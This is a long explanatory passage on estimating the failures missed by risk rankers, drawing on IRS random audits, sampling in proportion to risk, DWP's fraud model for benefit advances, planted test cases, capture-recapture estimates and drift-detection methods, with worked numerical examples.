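*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the IRS's National Research Program, which audited about 15,000 random returns a year. The IRS sorts all returns into groups by income and by the tax credits people claim, then draws at random within each group. It samples some groups more heavily than others, so it weights each audit by the number of returns it represents. If the IRS audits 500 of the million returns in a group, each audit has a weight of 2,000.

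The weighted results give an estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS also uses the research audits to train a risk score, the Discriminant Function. It then uses this score to choose returns for its other programme, the operational audits, which exist to recover money. A research audit checks a return almost line by line, while an operational audit looks at particular issues.

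The IRS trains the score on random audits rather than operational ones. The training data therefore covers returns of every kind, including those the score would have ranked low, which avoids the problem of selective labels. But leaving out operational audits gives up a lot of information. In Henderson and colleagues' tests, adding non-random audits to the training data improved selection.

The IRS stopped the random audits that preceded its National Research Program under political pressure after a congressional hearing in 1995, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024). The Service, an independent office within the IRS, writes that without these audits the agency could no longer update its selection formulas. It thinks the old formulas probably led the IRS to audit honest taxpayers more often and collect less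 money, but it gives no figures.

### A much smaller sample

The random programme is now far smaller than the one Henderson and colleagues describe. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists its size by year in *Tax Gap* (2024). The first sample, for tax year 2001, had 45,000 returns. From 2007 to 2014 the IRS audited between 12,500 and 14,200 a year, but for 2016 it audited only 3,400. The sample for 2021 was 4,000, and officials expected it to stay that size.

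Only 1,500 of those 4,000 were drawn at random from all returns. For these, a model grouped returns by how much they might reveal about new or recently unseen kinds of error, and the IRS picked at random within each group. It chose the other 2,500 because they were likely to need a large correction. The part that represents all taxpayers is therefore about a tenth the size of the old programme. With the same design, a sample one-tenth the size has a margin of error about three times as wide.

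GAO's counts stop at tax year 2021, so the figure of 4,000 for 2025 and 2026 is planned, not confirmed. The IRS finalised a memo on its annual sampling approach in August 2025, which suggests the programme was still running. But according to GAO's later updates, work on a process for validating the sampling models was on hold that May. TIGTA (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax, reports that the agency's staff fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025. Audit revenue dropped from roughly $10 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). A larger random sample seems unlikely in these conditions.

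Random audits are also slow. The IRS published its tax-gap estimate for 2014–2016 in October 2022. Its projection of a $688 billion gap for 2021 generally assumes the 2014–2016 compliance rates, so it cannot show whether compliance has changed since.

Auditors do not find every error, even when they check a return line by line. The IRS adjusts its results for differences in examiners' skill, which raises its estimate of the tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. By this estimate, auditors miss almost half of the underreported tax. GAO criticised the IRS for not having studied why they miss so much. Selecting returns at random removes the bias in which returns auditors see but does not correct their mistakes.

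### Sampling in proportion to risk

Henderson and colleagues wanted a single set of audits to recover money and also measure the tax gap. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, starts with a model that predicts the correction r̂ an audit would make to each return. It then converts the prediction into a sampling score, for example

ρ = exp(α × r̂)

where α controls how strongly the method favours risky returns. If two predictions differ by 2 units, the riskier return's score is 1.2 times the other's when α is 0.1, and 7.4 times when α is 1.

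The method groups returns with similar scores into bins. For each audit, it draws a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score, then picks a return from that bin at random. It can also reserve some audits for the returns with the highest predictions.

Every return's chance of selection, p, is therefore known. With r for the correction that auditors actually make and w for the return's weight in the population, the estimate is

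average error = (sum of w × r ÷ p over audited returns) ÷ (sum of w over all returns)

This is the same inverse weighting that counts missed failures in a review queue, except that it adds up dollars.

Suppose there are 100 returns with equal weights. Eighty low-risk returns each understate the tax by $100, and 20 high-risk returns each understate it by $2,000, so the true average understatement is $480. The IRS can do only ten audits, and each draw has a 20% chance of coming from the low-risk bin and an 80% chance of coming from the high-risk bin.

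| | Low-risk bin | High-risk bin |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 80 | 20 |
| Expected audits | 2 | 8 |
| Chance of selection (p) | 2.5% | 40% |
| Tax recovered | $200 | $16,000 |
| Tax recovered ÷ p | $8,000 | $40,000 |

The audits recover $16,200, or $1,620 each, which greatly overstates the average error. Dividing each amount by p before adding them up gives $48,000 for the 100 returns, or $480 each, which is correct. Ten audits drawn uniformly at random from all the returns would also give the right average in the long run, but they would recover only about $4,800.

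But the weights make the estimate less stable. Suppose one low-risk return hides $10,000. It contributes $100 to the true average, but it adds nothing to the estimate in the 39 of 40 samples that miss it and $4,000 in the one that includes it. Henderson and colleagues can limit such swings by giving every bin a minimum chance of selection, though this gives up some revenue.

### Revenue, bias and variance

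To test the method, Henderson and colleagues used the IRS's own random audits from 2006 to 2014 and treated them as the whole population of taxpayers. Each method chose 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000, using about 500 facts from each return. Results arrived a year late, so selection for 2008 could use only audits from 2006. They repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data.

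In the table, "greedy" selection always takes the returns with the highest predictions, while "partly random" selection replaces about a tenth of those with random returns. A model-based estimate fills in the unaudited returns with the model's predictions. Bias is the average difference between the estimated and true average error, and spread is the standard deviation of that difference.

| Selection | Source of the estimate | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
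|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Partly random | Model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Partly random | Random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Risk-proportional, highest revenue | Weighted audits | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Risk-proportional, steadier | Weighted audits | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Fully random | Random audits | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

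All the targeted methods recovered more than three times as much as random selection, and the differences among them were within the margin of error. The steadier risk-proportional version had 1.7 times the spread of a fully random sample. (Henderson and colleagues call this 1.7 times the variance, but it is the ratio of the standard deviations. The variance was about 2.8 times as large.)

Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 10% for partly random selection with a model-based estimate, and about 25% for the steadier, risk-proportional version of the unbiased method. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased method, partly because US agencies have had to produce statistically valid estimates of improper payments.

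A stronger reason to avoid a model-based estimate when checking for decoupling is that it can fail along with the ranker. If a new form of tax evasion appears on returns that the model scores as safe, the model doesn't select those returns for audit, and the estimate misses their errors. With weighted audits, the evasion eventually appears in the estimate, although a small sample may take years to show it clearly.

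Henderson and colleagues also tested a bonus for uncertainty, similar to the one in Meta's bandit. It shifted audits toward people with higher incomes without recovering more money. Corrections vary more among high earners, and the method could not distinguish this variation from a lack of data. A bonus for uncertainty can therefore waste reviews on items whose outcomes will always be hard to predict.

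Greedy selection probably looked better in this test than it would in practice. It audited about 6% of the pool each year, and its many mistakes gave it data on ordinary returns. The IRS would have to choose from more than 200 million returns, and Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration may be too weak at that scale.

### Race and the choice of target

Random audits can also test whether a ranker has the right target. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-paid workers.

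The researchers knew the true errors on returns that the IRS had audited at random, so they could simulate different rules for choosing which people who claimed the credit to audit. A rule designed to find the most unpaid tax did not audit Black claimants at a higher rate, but rules designed to avoid fruitless audits, or to find only wrongly claimed credits, tended to.

For example, one return might have a 90% chance of a $500 error, and another a 40% chance of a $10,000 error. A ranker that minimises fruitless audits picks the first, which should bring in $450, while one that maximises recovered tax picks the second, which should bring in $4,000. Both rankers may predict their own target perfectly, so no test of accuracy would reveal the conflict between the targets. In Henderson and colleagues' tests, the methods that recovered more money chose people with higher incomes.

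The smaller research sample will make such studies harder to repeat. According to GAO, it used to contain more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the credit, and the redesigned sample has fewer than 500.

### How many random reviews are enough

In the gift-card example, the fraud rate among the shop's 99,000 unreviewed purchases rises from about 0.1% to 1.1%. Reviewing a random 1,000 of them should therefore find about one fraud before the change and 11 after it.

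If the shop can spare only 50 random reviews a day, it needs 20 days to complete 1,000. The table shows how well it could detect the change sooner by raising an alarm once the number of frauds reached a set level.

| Days of random review | Expected finds before | Expected finds after | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 2 finds | 3% | 77% |
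| 10 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 3 finds | 1.5% | 92% |
| 20 | 1.0 | 11.1 | 4 finds | 2% | Over 99% |

These figures apply to a single test that begins when the fraud does. A shop that tested again every day would have more false alarms unless it set a higher alarm level.

A few days of random reviews that find no fraud are only weak evidence that little is being missed. Even after the change, there is a 57% chance that one day's 50 reviews contain no fraud. If n random reviews find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After five days without a find (250 reviews), the rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or nearly 1,200 missed frauds a day. After 20 days (1,000 reviews), it could be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 a day.

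Choosing the groups well can save most of this time. Suppose the shop takes ten of its 50 random reviews from the 2,000 daily gift-card purchases and the other 40 from the remaining 97,000. Before the change, 5% of gift-card purchases are fraudulent, so staff find one every other day on average. Afterwards the rate is 55%, and they find five or six a day. An alarm that goes off when staff find three in a day would detect the change on the first day with 97% probability.

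To estimate the total, the shop counts each gift-card fraud in the sample as 200 frauds and any other fraud as 2,425, so one chance find in the larger group changes the estimate a great deal. The shop also has to know in advance that gift cards deserve their own group. If fraudsters switched to a product among the other 97,000 purchases, the shop would take longer to notice because it has reduced its sample of those purchases.

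### A control group for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments of the benefit Universal Credit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that requests the model flagged between April 2024 and March 2025 were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random sample.

Staff review both flagged and control requests. They do not see a risk rating or learn that a referral came from the model, so the score cannot influence their verdicts directly. The control requests include some that the model rates low-risk, so DWP can find fraud the model misses.

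DWP writes that it combines random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". It may have sampled the same percentage of each group, which would keep the mix of an ordinary random sample. The phrase cannot mean that half the sample is high-risk, because then the sample's fraud rate would be at least half that of the high-risk requests, and the ratio of the high-risk rate to the sample rate could not exceed 2, as the reported ratio does.

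The ratio is more informative than queue precision. In the gift-card example, precision stays at 40%, but overall fraud rises from 0.5% to 1.5% of purchases, so the ratio falls from 80 to about 27. It also gives recall:

recall = ratio × share of items flagged

If DWP's model flagged 2% of requests, a ratio of 2.9 would mean it caught about 6% of the fraud. If it flagged 10%, it would catch 29%. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual share because DWP withholds the scale of the model's use.

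The control group also has not given DWP a precise measure of fraud. In a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), Peter Schofield, the department's most senior civil servant, writes that it has no formal random programme to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent. DWP infers the amount from wider statistics, which put fraud and error on advances between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. The model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests. Schofield argues that DWP's controls as a whole prevented much more, but without a random programme it is hard to tell how much of that was due to the model.

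DWP also found that the model worked poorly for some groups. It flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but reviewers confirmed fraud in the older group's referrals only 58% as often. This is good evidence that the model overestimated their risk, and DWP decided to retrain it.

The model flagged foreign nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and reviewers rejected about the same share of both groups' flagged requests. A well-calibrated ranker could produce this result if a larger share of foreign nationals' requests were fraudulent, though DWP treats it as an inconsistency. The published comparison covers only flagged requests, so it cannot show how much fraud the model misses in each group. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry in August 2026, satisfied that nationality is not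 a risk factor in the model (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Other inputs could still be correlated with nationality.

These results are not the latest. DWP sent MPs a letter about an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026.

### Planting known failures

An organisation can also plant test failures among the real cases and count how many the system catches. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A shop could plant 200 test purchases that copy confirmed frauds. If 160 of them reach the review queue, the ranker's estimated recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

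Measuring recall with planted cases takes far less work than random review. In the running example, before the gift-card wave, the shop would need about 32,000 random reviews to get the same precision. Planted cases also test the reviewers, which an ordinary random audit cannot do. If staff confirm 144 of the 160 planted frauds they see, they miss 10%. The IRS does not know the true answers, so it has to use a statistical model to estimate what its auditors miss.

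The method assumes that the ranker and the reviewers treat planted failures like real ones. If the shop copies last year's frauds, none of its test cases will involve gift cards. The ranker will still catch 80% of the test cases after the gift-card wave begins, even though its true recall is then 27%. Planted cases are therefore useful for detecting that a known warning sign has stopped working, perhaps because a data feed has broken, but they can reveal a new weakness only if someone thinks to test for it.

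The shop must also keep planted cases out of its training data and track records. Otherwise, 200 planted frauds could make a harmless product look dangerous. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted cases, or they will pass the test without showing how they handle real ones.

### Comparing two channels

Failures often come to light in two ways, and the overlap between them contains information about those that neither found. Suppose the ranker finds 400 failures, users report 150, and 40 are in both groups. Users reported 40 of the ranker's 400, or 10%. If they report 10% of all failures, then their 150 reports imply a total of 1,500:

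estimated total = 400 × 150 ÷ 40 = 1,500

The ranker and the users together found 400 + 150 − 40 = 510 different failures, so about 990 of the estimated 1,500 remain undiscovered. The ranker's estimated recall is 400 ÷ 1,500 = 27%. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. With an overlap of 40, the total could reasonably lie between about 1,100 and 1,900.

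The larger risk is that the two channels are not independent. If the ranker and cardholders tend to miss the same frauds, the estimated total is too low and the ranker looks better than it is. In the gift-card example, the ranker finds all 400 ordinary frauds and none of the 1,100 gift-card frauds. If cardholders report 10% of each kind, they report 40 ordinary frauds and 110 gift-card frauds, and the estimate is still right. But if they notice only 5% of gift-card frauds, they report 55 of them, for 95 reports in all. The estimated total is then 400 × 95 ÷ 40 = 950, when the true total is 1,500.

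The estimate can also be too high. When a platform removes a post quickly, few users have time to report it. If this cuts the overlap from 40 to 10, and total reports from 150 to 120, the estimate rises to 4,800. The method also requires a reliable way to match user reports to the posts the ranker found, and staff have to check the reports, since users sometimes complain about harmless posts.

Both this method and planted failures require fewer reviews because they rely on assumptions that the organisation cannot fully test from the same data. Even a small random audit helps check those assumptions. If the audit finds far more gift-card fraud than the two-channel estimate implies, cardholders are probably not noticing it.

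### The burden on honest people

The main objection to random audits is that they burden people whom nobody has reason to suspect. The Taxpayer Advocate Service writes that random tax audits make honest taxpayers "guinea pigs". These taxpayers have to find documents, may have to pay an adviser, and go through a stressful process to help the IRS improve its formulas. In Henderson and colleagues' data, 53% of random audits found less than $200. Henderson and colleagues add that an audit that finds nothing can seem unfair and may make people less compliant later.

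One defence of random audits is that without them, an outdated ranker would still send auditors to honest people. This argument is persuasive in principle, but nobody has measured how many fruitless audits the random programme prevents. Sampling in proportion to risk reduces the burden on honest people more directly. It lowered the share of fruitless audits to about 38%, but the estimate of the tax gap became less stable.

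The Taxpayer Advocate Service proposes to compensate people whose random audits find nothing wrong. In 1995 a congressional committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for the expenses of a random audit, but it never became law. Paying $3,000 to 53% of 1,500 people would cost the IRS about $2.4 million a year, a very small fraction of the $6.5 billion in audit revenue.

The Service also suggests waiving any unpaid tax that a random audit uncovers, unless there was fraud. People might then be more open with auditors, which would improve the data. But random selection alone would let some people keep money they owed, and other taxpayers may think that unfair.

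Random audits also use staff who could be recovering more money elsewhere. In Henderson and colleagues' test, a random audit recovered about $2,400 and a risk-proportional one about $7,700. Doing 1,500 random audits a year instead of risk-proportional ones would therefore cost the IRS about $8 million a year in lost revenue. This estimate is rough because the test used old data and a small pool of returns.

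The burden is much lighter in some other kinds of triage. A moderator, for example, can check a random post without its author knowing. DWP's checks delayed a typical approved advance by one day, though even a day may be hard for someone with no money. Staff may also resent checking items that look harmless, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues feared for fraud teams. DWP mixes control cases into the ordinary referrals, which should help because reviewers cannot tell which requests they could safely rush.

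Reviewing 50 random orders a day would take up 5% of the shop's review budget. If the last 50 places in the queue usually contain ten frauds, the shop would miss about 3,650 frauds a year that it would otherwise have caught. Without random review, it would learn of the gift-card wave only when disputes arrived after 60 days. Learning of it after ten days could prevent up to 55,000 frauds, if the shop could then stop them. On these assumptions, random review would prevent about as many frauds as it missed if such a wave came once in 15 years. The case for random review is weaker if cardholders notice new fraud quickly, or if the shop can't act on what it learns.

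## Monitoring without fresh labels

Random reviews take days to produce a clear result, and card disputes take weeks. Label-free monitors can raise an alarm within hours by comparing today's items and scores with those from a period when the ranker worked well. However, they miss changes that affect only which items are failures, and they may raise alarms over changes that don't harm the queue.

### Comparing scores over time

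The population stability index (PSI) is a common choice in finance. A team divides the scores into bands and compares the share of items in each band, pᵢ in the earlier period and qᵢ now:

PSI = sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ) over all bands

If the split between two bands moves from 50/50 to 60/40, the index is 0.1 × ln 1.2 − 0.1 × ln 0.8, or about 0.04. A common rule of thumb is that a value above 0.2 indicates drift, and reaching that threshold would take a split of about 72/28.

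PSI can miss large changes in a review queue because the queue holds so few of the items. If the share of purchases scoring above the review cut-off doubled from 1% to 2%, staff would have twice as many suspicious purchases as they could check. But PSI, calculated with one band above the cut-off and one below, would be only 0.007. A count of purchases above a fixed score would be a better alarm.

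The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bands. For every score, it compares the share of items at or below that score in the two periods, and it takes the largest gap, D. With n items in each period, the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if

D > 1.36 × √(2 ÷ n)

D has to exceed 6 percentage points with 1,000 items in each period, but only 0.6 points with 100,000. The doubling above produces a gap of at least one point, so a KS test on a full day's purchases would raise an alarm that PSI would not. Neither number indicates whether the extra high-scoring purchases are fraudulent.

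A team can run both tests on individual features as well as on the final score. Testing individual features works best for detecting broken data feeds. If a fault sets every product's past fraud rate to zero, the distribution of that feature changes completely on the first day, long before anyone could use reviewers' verdicts to measure the damage.

### Confidence and disagreement

A calibrated ranker's scores provide an estimate of its precision without any new reviews. If the 1,000 items in today's queue have an average score of 0.4, about 400 of them should be failures. The estimate stays correct when the mix of items changes, as long as each score still matches the true risk.

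Confidence-based estimates of precision go wrong when a feature stops predicting the outcome. For example, after fraudsters abandon a product, purchases of it keep their old scores of 0.4, so estimated precision stays at 40% while actual precision falls. According to Solozobov, a 2024 study by Kivimäki and colleagues found that confidence-based estimates can come close to a model's true performance, but that calibration fails under severe drift.

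Other monitors raise an alarm when a model becomes less certain. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, point out that such monitors miss errors a model makes with high confidence. They have engineers write rules that flag implausible results, such as an object in a video whose predicted type keeps changing. A shop could flag almost identical purchases that get very different scores. These rules can catch confident errors, but only the kinds an engineer has thought of.

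Another method is to run several models side by side and measure how often they disagree. Models trained on similar data tend to agree about familiar items and differ more about unfamiliar ones. For a queue, disagreement can be measured by the overlap between two rankers' selections. If they normally share 850 of their top 1,000 items and one week share only 600, something about the items has probably changed. But two rankers trained on the same reviewers' verdicts may both score gift cards too low, and comparing them won't reveal that error.

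Solozobov considers disagreement the most promising check against attackers who keep their inputs looking normal, though he has not tested it at scale. Like any label-free monitor, it cannot work if the joint distribution of the inputs has not changed. It could help against a cruder attack that leaves each feature's distribution unchanged but combines the features in new ways.

### Significant but not useful

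Tests that compare distributions can produce far too many alarms. Solozobov reports that when Eck and colleagues (2022) ran KS tests on deployed supply-chain models, every result was highly statistically significant but none was operationally meaningful. He also cites Lukats and colleagues (2024), who benchmarked detectors that use no labels and found that the detectors could not detect a change in P(Y | X) unless the inputs changed too.

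In a single-author preprint from April 2026, Solozobov studied 1.37 million loans. He trained a simple model on loans made through the lending platform Lending Club in 2008, then monitored it on each year's loans from 2009 to 2018. He added artificial concept drift that, by design, could not change any of the four label-free measures.

His results on the unaltered loans are more informative:

| Year | Loans that defaulted | Score PSI | Feature PSI | Monitors in alarm |
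|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13% | 0.01 | 0.51 | 2 of 4 |
| 2011 | 15% | 0.24 | 1.40 | 3 of 4 |
| 2013 | 16% | 1.03 | 1.89 | 4 of 4 |
| 2017 | 27% | 0.82 | 1.68 | 4 of 4 |

Two of the four monitors were in alarm from the first year, and all four were from 2012 onwards. Between 2013 and 2017 the default rate rose from 16% to 27%, but both PSI values fell. The published tables do not show how well the model ranked loans in each year, so it is unclear which alarms were justified.

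Once every alarm was on, the alarms gave little information about further damage. When Solozobov added heavy random noise to three features, the combined alarm level changed in only one of the ten years. In 2013 the noise raised both PSI values but moved the two confidence-based measures slightly back towards normal.

The thresholds caused some of the trouble. One monitor raised an alarm when the predictions' average entropy, a measure of uncertainty scaled from 0 to 1, passed 0.5. A model that correctly gave every loan a 13% risk of default would have an average entropy of 0.56 and set off the alarm on a normal day.

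A team can avoid this by setting thresholds from its own history. It can also update the comparison period every few months, but it may then miss a slow decline because each period looks much like the one before. In Solozobov's companion study of online fraud, feature PSI stayed below 0.07 for 182 days, so a threshold that is far too sensitive for one kind of data can rarely be reached in another.

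### Detectors that wait for labels

Older drift detectors use outcomes. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a model's overall error rate p since monitoring began. After t labelled items, the standard error is

s = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ t)

DDM stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest, and raises an alarm when the current p + s exceeds the stored p plus three times the stored s.

For a review queue, an error could mean a reviewed item that turns out to be harmless. Suppose precision has been 40% for ten days, with 1,000 reviews a day. The error rate is then 60% and its standard error, s, is 0.5 points, so DDM raises an alarm when the error rate plus s reaches 61.5%. If precision suddenly drops to 25%, the alarm comes after about 700 more reviews, which is less than a day.

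After 1,000 quiet days, however, the same drop would take about 6,600 reviews to detect, because the average includes so many old results. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) deals with this by keeping only a window of recent results. It compares older and newer parts of the window, and if their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part.

Both detectors have to wait for labels. If outcomes take 60 days to arrive, an alarm comes at least 60 days after the change. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam, 2023) cites earlier research showing that the delay between a faulty code change and the discovery of its bug ranges from one day to over 11 years. The paper treats 90 days as a reasonable wait before assuming that a change is clean.

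Uneven delays can also cause false alarms. Suppose customers report fraud within a day, but the shop waits 30 days before it labels a purchase genuine. When sales double before Christmas, reported frauds double at once, while the new genuine labels still come from last month's smaller sales. For a month, fraud seems to have risen from 0.5% to 1% of labelled purchases, although the true rate hasn't changed. The shop can avoid this by giving the detector only purchases that are at least 30 days old, but every alarm then comes a month late.

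If the labels come only from the queue, neither detector would flag the gift-card wave, even with immediate verdicts, because queue precision never changed.

### Predicting the model's own errors

Some newer methods try to raise an alarm only if a change makes the model worse. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the main model's errors. The second model only has to give higher values to items with large errors than to items with small ones, so its predictions don't have to be accurate.

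The researchers use labelled data to choose two thresholds, one that defines a large error and one above which the second model flags an item. In production they count the flagged items and apply the inequality

share of items with large errors ≥ share flagged − share wrongly flagged

Observing the last term requires labels, so the method assumes that wrong flags are no larger a share of all items than they were in the labelled data. This assumption avoids the general limit on label-free monitoring.

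Suppose the second model flagged 10% of items in the labelled data, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it now flags 16%, at least 14% of items have large errors under the assumption, up from 8%. The method raises an alarm if the rise exceeds sampling error plus a chosen tolerance.

The assumption can fail in ordinary circumstances. An advertising campaign might bring many honest customers to a product whose buyers the ranker used to misjudge. If the ranker now scores these customers correctly, the second model's extra flags are all wrong, and so is the alarm. In the gift-card wave, the second model would flag no more purchases than before, so there would be no alarm. The method guarantees a limit on false alarms, but it may miss some harmful changes.

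In one set of tests, Amoukou and colleagues withheld parts of the training data, such as most houses above the median on some feature, and gradually brought them back. Across more than 7,000 such changes, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not fully comparable because each version had its own definition of a harmful change.

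Real changes were harder to detect. The researchers trained models to predict income from each US state's 2014 census data, then applied them to other states and years. The method caught 48% of harmful changes, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler version caught 1% of harmful changes. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so many of the missed changes may have been too small to matter.

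### Disagreement among plausible models

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement more systematically. They train a neural network whose last layer represents a range of plausible models. For each batch of new items, they draw many sets of predictions from that range and compare each set with the main model's predictions. They use the largest disagreement rate as the test statistic.

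To set the alarm level, they repeat this on many random batches from a held-out part of the original data. If 95% of those batches have a maximum disagreement below 4%, a new batch with 5% disagreement sets off the alarm. When nothing has changed, about 5% of batches will set it off by chance. The monitor does not need the original training data after deployment, which helps when privacy rules prevent a company from keeping it.

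The method assumes that plausible models disagree more on the kinds of items the main model gets wrong. Nguyen and colleagues consider only harmful changes in which the inputs change too, so the method would again not cover the gift-card wave. They report few false alarms on harmless changes and detection rates competitive with earlier methods. Their data included heart-disease records, photographs, tissue images and hospital records for predicting death within 14 days.

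None of these tests involved a review queue, where the method would need some adjustment. A fraud ranker gives most purchases a very low risk, so all plausible versions of the ranker would label nearly everything genuine and rarely disagree. It would be more useful to measure how much the versions' top 1,000 purchases differ.

### Betting against stability

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond label-free monitoring by using true outcomes. The method measures how surprising each outcome is, for example by its distance from the model's prediction. It then calculates p, the share of outcomes seen so far that are at least as surprising, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

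The monitor then makes a series of imaginary bets, starting with a stake of 1. A bet on surprising outcomes multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so an outcome with p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the data are stable, these bets break even on average, and the probability that the stake ever reaches a level c is at most 1 ÷ c. A large stake is therefore evidence of change. With an alarm at 100, the risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

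A harmless change in the inputs could also make outcomes more or less surprising. To correct for this, Prinster and colleagues give more weight to past items that resemble the new ones. If purchases by young customers become twice as common, each past purchase by a young customer gets twice the weight. A second monitor tracks only the inputs and determines when this correction begins.

The two monitors together suggest a cause. If only the main one raises an alarm, the link between features and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the diagnosis is a change in the inputs that is too extreme to correct. The diagnosis would be the same if the link had changed too, so alarms from both monitors don't prove that the features still work.

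In tests where the link did change, the method was much faster than one that tracks errors directly. Both had the same limit on false alarms:

| Data | Outcomes needed by *WATCH* | Outcomes needed by tracking errors |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconducting materials | 173 | 803 |

The advantage was smaller for versions that reset themselves and allow occasional false alarms. For medical spending, these needed 102 outcomes compared with 111; for bicycles, 156 compared with 154; and for superconductors, 143 compared with 193.

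The false-alarm limit depends on items being independent while nothing is changing. Fraud often arrives in bursts, so a payment queue breaks this assumption even on a normal day, and the actual false-alarm rate could be higher than 1%. In a later version of the paper, Prinster and colleagues also corrected their general theorem, which had left out a condition about the order of past items.

A shop could use the same idea for its random audits. A betting monitor allows for repeated daily tests, which would normally raise more false alarms. Suppose the normal fraud rate among unreviewed purchases is 0.1%, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 1.1%. Each fraud in the random sample multiplies the stake by 1.1 ÷ 0.1 = 11, and each genuine purchase multiplies it by 98.9 ÷ 99.9 = 0.99. Three frauds in five days of 50 reviews would raise the stake from 1 to about 111 and set off the alarm. The stake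 shrinks during quiet periods, so the shop would need to reset it from time to time and accept more false alarms over the years.

### Checking one feature at a time

A general alarm does not identify which feature has failed. *The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model* (2022) describes a way to use labelled data to find the groups of items on which a model has become worse. For a class feature, a team can do something similar with bands of scores. As in multicalibration, items with the same score should fail equally often whatever the feature's value:

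P(failure | score = s, feature = z) = s, for every s and z

Suppose a platform looks at posts that score about 0.6 and separates those that contain a suspicious emoji from the rest:

| Posts scoring about 0.6 | Violations in March | Violations in June |
|---|---|---|
| With the emoji | 59% | 31% |
| Without the emoji | 61% | 60% |

By June the ranker gives the emoji too much weight. If only a tenth of the posts in this band contain it, the overall violation rate falls from about 61% to 57%, which a team could easily mistake for chance. Comparing posts with and without the emoji makes the problem obvious, and fewer than 50 labelled posts of each kind would usually be enough to detect it.

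Reviewers' ordinary verdicts supply the labels for bands above the cut-off. About 150 verdicts from each period give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 40% to 25%. Low bands are much harder to check, because they need random reviews and failures there are rare. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 labels from each period, so a team can realistically look only for large increases there.

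A team can also check the feature by training a second ranker without it and comparing the two queues. This requires few new labels, because items that both rankers select do not affect the comparison. If two queues of 1,000 items share 900, only the 100 unique to each queue need labels. Staff already review the live ranker's 100, so they would need to review only 100 more.

Suppose that each day 100 items are selected only when the ranking uses the feature, and 100 others only when it doesn't. If the first group includes 40 failures and the second includes 15, the feature helps staff find 25 more failures a day. If the figures are later 18 and 17, it has almost stopped helping, although the shop should pool several days because chance alone can easily shift the difference by five or ten. Counting the items on which the lists differ requires no labels, and if the count is close to zero, the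 feature hardly affects the queue.

The removal test measures whether the ranker depends on a feature, not whether the feature still predicts failures. If two features both indicate a stolen account, removing one may change nothing because the ranker still has the other. A team can remove related features together, or use the score-band check to examine each feature's link to failure separately.

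Chitsazian and colleagues tried to monitor features without waiting for labels. They studied models that predict which code changes will cause bugs, using data from 20 open-source projects. They used an explanation method to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction, and treated a shift in those contributions as a sign of drift. They then checked how well the resulting alarms matched those from detectors that used labels. The level of agreement depended on which performance measure the label-based detector tracked and on whether the researchers had first balanced the numbers of faulty and clean changes.

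That agreement is only indirect evidence, because the label-based detectors may have been wrong. The explanations, like other label-free measures, also cannot show that the same kinds of code change have started to cause more bugs. A change in the explanations, like a shift in feature importance, is a reason to run the labelled checks.

### Responding to an alarm

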